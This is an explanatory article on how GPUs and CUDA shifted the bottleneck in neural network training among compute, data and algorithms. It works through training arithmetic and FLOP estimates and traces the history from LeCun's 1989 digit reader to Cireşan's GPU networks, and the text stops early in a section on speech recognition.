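# How GPU computing changed what limits neural network training

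## What training a neural network requires

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The numbers the network multiplies by are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the output is inaccurate.

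The training procedure that researchers still use was already popular in the 1980s, but networks stayed small until about 2009, largely because research groups could not afford processors fast enough to train bigger ones. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that run the same operation on many numbers at once, and manufacturers first built them to draw images on a screen. Deep networks became affordable to train once programmers could use GPUs for general calculation, above all through CUDA, the platform that Nvidia released in 2007. Researchers then turned to collecting labelled examples and improving training methods. It is less clear whether processors had stopped being the obstacle, and the answer depends on what resources training uses.

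### Parameters and the training step

A neural network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, sums the products, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as setting negative values to zero, before passing the results to the next layer. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

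*Automatic Differentiation*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through one complete training step on a model small enough to follow by hand. The model is a straight line with two parameters, a starting height and a slope. The data are three points with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and correct outputs 1, 1 and 0, respectively. Training starts with the height at 1 and the slope at 0.

The forward pass computes the model's outputs, here 1, 1 and 1. The next operation compares them with the correct outputs and reduces the error to one number, the loss. Adding the squared differences gives a loss of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The backward pass then calculates how quickly the loss would change with each parameter. These rates form the gradient, and here they are 2 for the height and 4 for the slope. Both are positive, so both parameters should decrease. The update subtracts a small multiple of the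 gradient, here one tenth, which gives a height of 0.8 and a slope of −0.4. After a second forward pass, the loss is 0.4.

Training a large network means repeating this step many thousands of times, each time on a fresh batch of examples. This is feasible only because the backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the exact gradient for every parameter in one sweep, however many the model has. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first. Working forward from the inputs instead would take one sweep per parameter.

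In a real network each of these stages is a product of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Dive into Deep Learning's *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs* sets out the case of two layers. Write x for the input, W₁ and W₂ for the two tables of parameters, and φ for the non-linear function. The forward pass is

h = φ(W₁x), then output = W₂h.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the backward pass multiplies g by h to get the gradient for W₂. It also multiplies g by the transpose of W₂ to carry the error signal back to the first layer. There it scales the signal by the slope of φ and multiplies it by x to get the gradient for W₁. Because the backward pass needs h and x again, the computer has to keep such intermediate values in memory until the pass is over. This is one reason training takes far more memory than using a finished network,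 and the memory required grows with the number of layers and the size of the batch.

### Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication

In this field, "compute" means either the amount of arithmetic done or the capacity to do it. The amount is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Almost all the FLOP in training go into matrix multiplication.

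*Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces Yangqing Jia's timings for an image-recognition network of the AlexNet design. The layers that run as matrix multiplication took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on a central processor (CPU). A typical layer, according to Warden, multiplies a 256 by 1,152 matrix by a 1,152 by 192 matrix. This takes about 57 million multiplications and nearly as many additions, and a network can have dozens of such layers.

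Some of these layers are matrix multiplications in a less obvious form. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, slides a small grid of parameters across the picture and computes a sum of products at each position. To turn this into a matrix multiplication, programmers copy each patch of the picture into a column of a large table, then multiply the table by the parameters. Because the patches overlap, the table stores the same pixels several times. According to Warden, the conversion is still worthwhile because decades of work on scientific software had produced very fast routines for multiplying large matrices, and because the benefit of regular memory access outweighs the duplicated storage. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes matrix multiplication as a fundamental building block of fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers.

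Each number in the resulting table is a separate sum that does not depend on the others, so a chip with many arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once. Larger matrices also let the chip do more arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide to training large models How To Scale Your Model, points out that the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size, while the data to be moved grows only with the square. Doubling the sides of two square matrices therefore gives the chip eight times the arithmetic but only four times the data.

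How long a training run takes depends on the speed of the processor's memory as well as its arithmetic, and a FLOP count covers only the arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the training of one layer of the language model BERT on Nvidia V100 GPUs. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Normalising operations, which rescale the numbers between layers, made up 0.17% of the arithmetic but took 25.5% of the time. They do so little arithmetic on each number that memory speed limits them, so faster arithmetic units would hardly help. The measurement covers one layer with 2020 software, and Ivanov and colleagues made that layer about 1.3 times faster by rearranging how data moved.

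### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For such models there is a simple estimate of training compute, the total FLOP spent on training one model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in a training step. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass computes the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is needed to compute the gradients in the layer before. Each of these takes another 2. *TESSERA v2* (2026), which applies the same accounting to a model of satellite observations,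 derives all three terms for a single layer.

Training a network of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, equates compute with the speed the hardware achieves multiplied by the training time in seconds. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would therefore need 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days. A processor that sustained 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would need about 380 years.

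Training time depends on the speed the GPUs sustain, which can be well below their peak. Ivanov and colleagues noted that even Megatron, a carefully optimised training program, reportedly reached only 30% of its GPUs' peak speed, so a training time estimated from the peak speed on a chip's data sheet can be too short by a factor of three.

The rule also reproduces published totals. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. The chip in the example would take 25 years to do that much computation, so a run of that size has to use many chips at once.

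The 6 sometimes needs correcting. The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer compares tokens with one another, because those comparisons involve no parameters. For GPT-3 and its contemporaries, attention was typically under 10% of the total computation, but its share grows with the length of text that the model handles at once. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention to all other computation as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). For a width of about 8,000, attention therefore takes as much computation as everything else at around 64,000 tokens.

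Another exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Its compute depends on the parameters active for a given token, which can be a small part of the total. The plain rule fits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, also finds that the backward pass of a network's first layer takes only as much compute as the forward pass, presumably because no gradient has to be computed for an earlier layer. This hardly affects the total compute for a deep network.

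*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses this estimate for the dense Qwen3 models and extends it to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates answers and is trained to favor the better ones. Each token requires one forward pass to generate it, a second forward pass by a reference copy of the model, and the usual training computation, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

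The rule counts tokens processed, so training on the same text twice takes twice the compute but adds no new data.

### Overfitting

A network with more parameters can represent more complicated patterns, including ones that occur only by chance in the training examples. When the network fits these chance patterns, its error on the training examples keeps falling while its error on new examples stops falling or rises. This is called overfitting, and researchers detect it by holding back some examples from training and measuring the network's error on them.

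The three points from the earlier example show this. No straight line passes through all of them, and the best one has a loss of about 0.17. A parabola, which has one more parameter, passes through them exactly, for a loss of zero. But for the input 3, the parabola gives −2 and the line about −0.3. If the three outputs contain some measurement error, the parabola has fitted that error, which then affects its predictions for inputs where there are no data. With thirty points, the parabola could no longer pass through every one, and only a trend shared by most of them could make it differ much from the line.

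A neural network with more parameters needs more examples to determine their values. Kaplan and colleagues measured this relationship for language models by training transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, and that increasing only the model size or only the amount of data brings diminishing returns.

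They also found that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given loss after seeing fewer tokens. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a large network needs less text to match a small one but more text to get the full benefit of its size.

### Three inputs, and a test for the bottleneck

Teaching slides from the University of Colorado describe training as an algorithm learning from data on a processor. Training therefore requires compute, data and algorithms. The amount of compute depends on the processors and how long they run. Data are the examples the network learns from. Algorithms, in the broad sense, include the design of the network, the update rule and every other choice of method.

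People use "bottleneck" loosely, often for whichever of these inputs is most expensive or most annoying to obtain. More strictly, the bottleneck at any moment is the input that would lower the error most if it were doubled while the others stayed the same.

The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results can be used to apply this test. It predicts the loss on held-out text from a model's size and the amount of training data, assuming there is enough compute to train until the loss stops improving. For a network with 1 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens of training data, doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by about 6%. Doubling the size of the network, the obvious use for extra compute when there is no more text, lowers it by less than 0.1%. Data are therefore the bottleneck, and a faster processor would be of almost no use. If the same network has 20 billion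 tokens, doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by about 1%, while doubling the size of the network lowers it by nearly 4%. Compute is then the bottleneck, even though the processors are the same.

The percentages come from one kind of model and one collection of text in 2020. Later scaling laws (fitted formulas of this type) gave different numbers, but the reversal does not depend on the exact values.

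The test has three weaknesses. Doubling applies to chips and examples but not to algorithms, where the nearest equivalent is to substitute a better method, keep compute and data fixed, and measure how far the error falls. The test also ignores price, which matters to a laboratory with a fixed budget because a second batch of hand-labelled photographs may cost far more than a second GPU. Finally, the answer can differ between two groups in the same year if one has a small fixed dataset and the other can collect text from the whole web.

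Even so, the test makes the claim about GPUs specific enough to check. Faster arithmetic relieves a shortage of compute only until researchers train larger networks for longer, when processors may again limit results. So in what sense, and for how long, did GPUs move the bottleneck away from processors?

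## 1989–2009: from scarce processing power to CUDA

### A digit reader that took three days to train

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training made 23 passes through the images and took three days on a Sun workstation.

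The amount of arithmetic was tiny by later standards. One forward pass took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions. With the backward passes included, the whole run came to roughly

6 × 64,000 × 23 × 7,291 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

The calculation starts from the number of multiplications rather than parameters because a convolutional layer uses each parameter at many positions in the image. Spread over three days, the total computation averages about 250,000 FLOP/s. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish it in under a millisecond, if a network this small could keep the chip busy.

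The need to generalise, as well as slow processors, limited the network's size. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a second network for the same task and explains that a fully connected design would have had far too many parameters to generalise correctly. In this network, large groups of units shared their parameters, so it had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters. Le Cun and colleagues had arrived at it by pruning a design with four times as many parameters. By the paper's reasoning, a faster workstation alone would not have justified a larger network.

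The data also limited accuracy directly. About half of the network's confusions between digits came from images that the Postal Service's contractors had badly cropped from the postal code, and another quarter came from wrong labels.

Faster hardware was already available for running a trained network. After training the second network on a workstation, which took about three days, the group ran it on a signal-processing chip from AT&T that classified more than 30 digits a second. At that speed, the arithmetic for 30 passes over the 9,840 training images, including the backward passes, would have taken about eight hours.

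### Rebuilding the digit reader in 2022

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 9,760-parameter network in modern software to see what three decades had changed. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and used the same numbers of training and test images. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

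Faster hardware cut the training time from three days to about 90 seconds on a laptop's CPU, a factor of roughly 3,000. Karpathy found that using extra compute for more passes over the same images made no substantial difference to accuracy. Training on an A100, an Nvidia GPU for data centres, was slower than on the laptop, most likely because the network was small and processed one image at a time.

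He then changed the methods one after another. He replaced the squared error with a loss function suited to choosing among categories, and the plain gradient step with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. He then used data augmentation, making extra training examples by shifting the existing images by up to one pixel. Finally, he added dropout, which sets a random quarter of one layer's inputs to zero at each step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them, and switched to a non-linear function that turns negative values into zero.

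| Version of the network | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| New loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| New loss function and AdamW | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, with shifted images | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, with dropout and the new non-linear function | 7,291 | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the new methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

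The new loss function had no clear effect on the test digits, since a difference of a few errors on 2,007 images can be chance. Together the new methods cut the errors by about 60%, and augmentation brought the largest single drop. Using the old methods with seven times as much data cut the errors by about a third.

Both gains required more processor time. Karpathy estimated that the new methods would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve, because augmentation and dropout need more passes. He trained on the larger dataset for 100 passes, so the network processed 5 million images, about 30 times as many as in 1989. That would have taken the original workstation about three months.

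By the doubling test, this network gained little from extra compute alone but a lot from extra data or better methods. But a research group had to compute for longer to benefit from either. Karpathy also expected that any further large gain would need a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

### Why networks stayed small and shallow

Neural networks were very popular in the early 1990s and then lost ground. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those mentioning support vector machines were more likely to be.

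A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, and it classifies a new example by comparing it with selected training examples. Its training problem has a single best solution, which standard procedures find reliably. Training a neural network from different starting points can produce different parameters. Simard and colleagues thought neural network research had slowed because people believed that training a network required "arcane black magic".

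Support vector machines and convolutional networks were close in accuracy on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. In the comparison that Simard and colleagues compiled, a specialised support vector machine had an error rate of 0.6%, and LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, had 0.8%. Their own convolutional network reached 0.4%, the best result they knew of.

Simard and colleagues credited this mainly to a larger training set, which they made by distorting the images. A program moved every pixel by a small random amount and smoothed the movements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, which imitates the unsteadiness of a hand. For a simple fully connected network, these distortions cut the error from 1.6% to 0.7%. Nobody had to label the new images, but the network had to process them, so augmentation made up for a shortage of data by using more compute. They noted that their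 hardware was about 30 times faster than that of eight years earlier, which let them run hundreds of passes over the training set. They also suspected that some of the complicated tricks in earlier work had only compensated for slow computers.

Outside of convolutional networks, most research used networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), because networks with more than two or three layers were hard to train. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) reported that gradient descent worked well on deep autoencoders only if the starting parameters were already close to a good solution, and they offered a way to find such parameters. Autoencoders compress an input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it.

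In the related method for deep belief networks, researchers trained one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learned to model the raw input, the second the output of the first, and so on. This step, called pretraining, supported the belief that backpropagation alone could not train a deep network. Researchers may also have lacked the computing power to train such networks enough, but testing that explanation required faster machines.

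Even with pretraining, the networks were small. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed four models from recent papers on deep belief networks, with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train one with 100 million. They acknowledged that their list might omit larger models, but attributed the gap partly to training times that could run to weeks on a single CPU.

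CPUs were no longer getting much faster because power consumption had begun to limit clock speeds, so manufacturers added cores instead. Extra cores help when each can process its own share of the examples and combine the results at the end. Neural network training is harder to divide this way because each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. The work within an update can run in parallel, but it consists of thousands of very small pieces, which suited GPUs much better than CPUs with a few cores.

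### A network disguised as a drawing

A GPU draws a scene as many triangles and calculates a colour for every pixel inside each one. By the early 2000s, programmers could write this calculation themselves as a short program called a pixel shader, which the GPU ran once for every pixel. The shader could look up values in textures, the images that normally give surfaces their appearance. A colour is a set of numbers, so a programmer could store other numbers in a texture and have the GPU calculate with them.

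Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this method to find text in images. They collected many inputs into one table, so that each layer became a single matrix multiplication, and stored the inputs and the parameters as two textures. They then had the GPU draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader multiplied row i of the parameters by column j of the inputs, added up the products and wrote the sum as the pixel's colour. Another drawing pass applied the non-linear function. The resulting image was the layer's output and served as a texture for the next layer.

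Oh and Jung reported that an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro card was 20 times faster than a CPU. They measured this when running an already trained network with only 30 units in each hidden layer, and they gave no details of the CPU program. Creating the textures took 88% of the GPU's time, while the matrix multiplication took about 6%.

Training was harder to express as graphics operations. In 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on MNIST with about twenty different shaders for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Shaders could not pass results to neighbouring pixels, so even adding up a row of products took several drawing passes. The connection to the CPU was slow, so the parameters stayed on the card and the CPU sent training images in groups of 1,000. Even so, the connection slowed training unless the network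 had at least 300 hidden units, which gave the GPU enough arithmetic to do for each number transferred.

With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as plain code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's tuned mathematics library made training on the same CPU 2.2 times as fast as with plain code, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. With 200 hidden units, the CPU with the tuned library was faster than the GPU.

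A card from ATI was 7 times as fast as the plain code, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers. Training adds up many tiny changes to each parameter, and rounding to 24 bits lost part of them. The resulting network made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU.

Despite these problems, Steinkraus and colleagues preferred GPUs to hardware built specially for machine learning. They had worked with analog chips and other special machines, and described such hardware as expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost between $200 and $500, and each new generation ran the old code faster. They ruled out running support vector machines and decision trees on the GPU because those methods access memory too often. Neural networks suited the GPU better, as long as the parameters stayed on the card.

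In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) used pixel shaders to run convolutional networks on a GPU, 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the ordinary implementation. Much of this speedup was available without a GPU, since rewriting the convolutions as matrix multiplications and using a tuned library made the CPU version 2.4 to 3.0 times faster.

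Few machine-learning researchers had the skills for this kind of work. *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008) describes two problems with using GPUs. Programmers had to master shading languages, which required some knowledge of computer graphics, and the CPU had to prepare data fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

### How CUDA organises the work

With CUDA, programmers no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations. They write a function in a C-like language for a single thread, and the GPU runs it in thousands of threads at once. Each thread has its own number, which determines the data it uses. For example, when a program adds two lists of a million numbers, thread 1 adds the first pair, thread 2 adds the second, and so on.

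Raina and colleagues used an Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, which has 240 simple cores grouped into 30 multiprocessors of eight cores each. The programmer divides the threads into blocks, and the hardware assigns each block to one multiprocessor. Threads in the same block can wait for one another and exchange intermediate results, which pixel shaders could not do.

Threads exchange these results through shared memory, a small, fast store inside each multiprocessor. On the GTX 280 it held only 16 KB. The parameters and training examples are in global memory, which every thread can reach. The card had 1 GB of global memory, which ran at about 100 GB per second, roughly a tenth as fast as shared memory.

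Global memory reaches that speed only when accesses are coalesced, meaning that neighbouring threads read neighbouring locations, so the hardware can fetch the values together. If a matrix is stored row by row, threads reading along a row have coalesced accesses, but threads reading down a column access locations a whole row apart, and the card has to make many separate fetches. Two programs that do the same arithmetic can therefore run at very different speeds.

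Even a coalesced fetch takes much longer than a multiplication. A CPU shortens these waits with large caches, which keep recently used data close to the core. A GPU uses most of that space for arithmetic units, and when one block is waiting for data, the multiprocessor switches to another that is ready. The switch takes very little time, but the method works only if there are many more threads than cores. Multiplying two 1000 × 1000 matrices produces a million separate sums, which is enough, but a small network that processes one example at a time may have only a few hundred.

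### Arithmetic intensity

Large matrices and batches also help because they let the GPU reuse data. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

Take the product of two 1000 × 1000 matrices. Each of the million results needs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 10⁹ FLOP in total. The two input matrices and the result hold 3 million numbers, and at 4 bytes per number they take up 12 million bytes. If each number moves only once, the arithmetic intensity is

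2 × 10⁹ FLOP ÷ 1.2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 167 FLOP per byte.

The GTX 280 has a peak speed of just under 10¹² FLOP/s and moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second, so a program must do about 10 floating-point operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. At 167 operations per byte, the arithmetic takes at least 2 milliseconds and the memory traffic only about 0.1 milliseconds.

A simple program falls far short of this. If every thread fetches its own row and column from global memory, the threads together read 8 × 10⁹ bytes. This takes 80 milliseconds, and the intensity is only 0.25. Shared memory solves the problem:

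1. A block of 256 threads takes responsibility for a 16 × 16 square of the result.
2. The threads copy a 16 × 16 piece of each input matrix into shared memory, with each thread fetching one number from each piece.
3. They wait until all the numbers have arrived.
4. Each thread multiplies the pairs it needs and adds the products to its running sum.
5. The block moves on to the next two pieces until it has covered the full rows and columns.

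Sixteen threads now use each number that the block fetches, so the memory traffic takes about 5 milliseconds instead of 80. Larger squares reduce this time further, to less than the arithmetic takes.

The same calculation explains why batches help. For a layer with 1000 × 1000 parameters, the GPU has to read 4 million bytes of parameters to perform 2 million FLOP on a single example, an intensity of 0.5 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, the GTX 280 could reach only about 5% of its peak speed. With a batch of 192 examples, the GPU uses each parameter it reads 192 times, and the intensity rises to about 69. Memory stops being the limit at a batch size of roughly 20.

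Data must also travel between the computer's main memory and the card, over a much slower connection. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1000 × 1000 matrices that started in main memory, the operation took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent on transfers. They therefore kept all the parameters in the GPU's global memory throughout training, copied examples over in large chunks, and copied the parameters back only at the end.

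### The 2009 comparison

Raina and colleagues tested this approach on the restricted Boltzmann machine, the one-layer model that forms each layer of a deep belief network. It has visible units, which hold the pixels, and hidden units, and every visible unit is connected to every hidden one. In a training step, the program computes the hidden units from the pixels, reconstructs the pixels from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units again. It then adjusts the parameters to make the model's reconstructions more like the data. With a batch of 192 examples, nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication.

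They compared the GTX 280 with the 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU in the same computer. They tried two highly optimised libraries on the CPU and reported results for the faster one. The GPU times include the transfers. The table shows how long each took to process a million small patches of natural images.

| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
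| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Training the largest model on 10 million examples would take two weeks on the CPU and less than five hours on the GPU. Raina and colleagues wanted to train on tens of millions, and unlabelled images were easy to get, so compute was the bottleneck for this kind of work.

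They attributed the higher speed-ups to large matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. Their timings only partly support this. Between the models with 4.2 million and 45 million parameters, the GPU's time per parameter fell by about 13%, while the CPU's nearly quadrupled. Most of the rise in the speed-up from 16 to 73 times therefore came from the CPU slowing down on large models, for reasons the paper does not explain. The speed-up was real for anyone training a model of that size with those libraries, but it does not mean that the GPU's arithmetic was 73 times as fast.

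The GPU's advantage was smaller when Raina and colleagues trained networks in which each group of hidden units received input from only one patch of the image, with neighbouring patches overlapping. These networks need many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones, and the GPU was only about 10 times faster. Still, the design let them train a four-layer network with 96 million parameters, and they estimated that the GPU cut the training time for a network of about this size from several weeks to around a day.

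For sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few learned building blocks, the GPU was 5 to 15 times faster than the CPU. The CPU ran existing Matlab code, while the GPU ran a new algorithm in which each thread adjusted a single number, so the speed-up cannot be credited to the hardware alone. For convolutions, the GPU was over 100 times faster than CPU versions written in C or Matlab, but this figure also depended on the choice of CPU program.

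All these experiments measured running time. Raina and colleagues did not test whether their 96-million-parameter network recognised anything better than a small one. They expected larger networks to give better results, and pointed to language tasks in which simple models had beaten complex ones because researchers could train the simple models on far more text. They kept the layer-by-layer pretraining, so they did not test whether a GPU could make plain backpropagation work on deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues tried that the following year.

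## 2010–2011: plain backpropagation on graphics cards, and the dispute over the speed-up

### Five plain networks

By 2010, researchers who trained deep networks mostly relied on pretraining or convolutional layers, because plain backpropagation seemed to fail with more than a few layers. One known reason was the vanishing gradient. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the network's parameters and the slopes of its activation functions. If these are mostly small, the signal shrinks exponentially on its way back, and the first layers learn very slowly. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks could not be trained this way or just needed more training time.

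They trained five fully connected networks to read the MNIST digits on a GTX 280, the card that Raina and colleagues had used. The networks started from random parameters, without pretraining, and had no convolutional layers. The program updated the parameters after every image, in steps that became smaller during training.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
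| 2 | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39 errors, set by a convolutional network with pretraining. A difference of four errors could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that a plain network had matched the more complicated methods.

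The GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's CPU. At that ratio, the largest network would have needed about six months to train on the CPU, and the smallest more than five weeks. Networks of all these sizes could get below 1% error in under two hours on the GPU, equivalent to about three days on the CPU.

It had been hard to tell whether backpropagation could not train deep networks or whether training them simply took too long. In this experiment, extra computing time helped even with nine hidden layers, so for this task the obstacle had been computing time. The table is weaker evidence for the value of depth, because the first four networks increased in both depth and size. The nine-layer network had more parameters than the four-layer one and made three more errors.

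### Hardware against algorithms

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. Older results on the same digits provide a rough test of their claim about hardware.

In 2003, Simard and colleagues had trained a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units, also on distorted images, and reached an error of 0.7%. The 2010 network had about 19 times as many parameters and halved that error with much the same method, so most of the improvement came from hardware. But the 2003 paper also reported a convolutional network that reached 0.4% on a CPU. Its better design had already achieved nearly all of the improvement that the plain network later gained from seven more years of hardware progress and five days on a GPU. On MNIST, compute could substitute for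 a better algorithm, but the comparison does not show that compute mattered more.

The plain network also depended on distorting the training images. Before every pass through the training set, the program rotated or slanted each digit, scaled it, and warped it as Simard and colleagues had done, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It rotated or slanted ones and sevens half as much as other digits because the two look alike. The update counts in the paper imply that the largest network processed roughly 100 million images, all made from 60,000 labelled ones.

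In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues measured how much the distortions contributed. They trained the 800-unit network seven times on the original images and seven times on distorted ones. The average error fell from 1.80% without distortions to 0.69% with them, or 111 fewer misclassified test digits. Moving from this network to the one with 12 million parameters eliminated only about 34 more errors. They also reported that distortions were essential to keep the largest networks from overfitting.

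Labelled data were therefore already scarce in 2010, and augmentation again used compute to make up for the shortage. Distorting all 60,000 images took 93 seconds on the CPU, about as long as the GPU took to train on them. To keep the GPU busy, the group had to move the slowest part of the distortion program onto the card, which cut the distortion time to 9 seconds.

### More photographs or a larger network

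*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) provides a clearer test of which resource limited training. It describes a CUDA program for convolutional networks that let the user choose the number and size of the layers, which earlier GPU versions had fixed to suit the hardware. One of the test sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images in each.

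They varied the number of maps per layer, where a map is the grid of outputs that one set of sliding parameters produces. They also tried randomly shifting the training images by up to 5%.

| Maps per layer | Shifted images | Test error | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 28.87% | 93 seconds |
| 100 | yes | 20.26% | 111 seconds |
| 200 | yes | 19.90% | 248 seconds |
| 300 | yes | 19.51% | 532 seconds |
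| 400 | yes | 19.54% | 875 seconds |

Shifting the images lowered the error by 8.6 percentage points and made each pass take about a fifth longer. Quadrupling the number of maps made each pass take eight times as long but lowered the error by only another 0.7 points, and the last increase, from 300 maps to 400, gave no improvement. With this design and 50,000 photographs, the amount of data limited accuracy.

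Augmentation could make up for missing photographs only when researchers knew which changes would leave the label correct. NORB is a collection of toy photographs whose training set has only five different toys per category. Small shifts reduced the error on it from 7.9% to 4.7%, but rotation and warping seemed to increase the error. Rotation and warping imitate variation in flat handwriting, but they don't reproduce how a solid object's appearance changes with the viewing angle. Cireşan and colleagues had to change the algorithm by adding a layer of hand-designed contrast filters to reduce the error to 2.5%.

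With a larger labelled dataset, compute became the limit again. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters. One pass through the images took 3.4 hours on a GPU. On a CPU, the forward computation alone took 27 hours, and they estimated that full training would have taken more than a year. The network misread 6.5% of the test characters, compared with 10% for the best earlier method.

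The group also used GPU time to train committees of networks, whose outputs it averaged. The networks make partly different mistakes, and averaging tends to cancel them. In March 2011 a committee of seven plain networks reached an error rate of 0.31% on MNIST. Six had trained on digits stretched or squeezed to a different width for each network, and the seventh on the original digits. By February 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks had reached 0.23%, close to the estimated human error of 0.2%, although its members averaged 0.44%. Each member took almost 14 hours to train, so the committee used about 20 days of GPU time. On a set of German traffic signs, a committee of 25 networks had an error rate of 0.54%, about half that of people, after 37 hours of training on four GPUs.

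### Speech recognition

George Dahl, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, Geoffrey Hinton and others trained deep networks for speech recognition on GPUs in the same period. A speech recogniser estimates which speech sound each short slice of a recording contains, then searches for the most likely sequence of words. Older systems estimated the sounds with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a sum of bell curves, whereas the new systems used a neural network.

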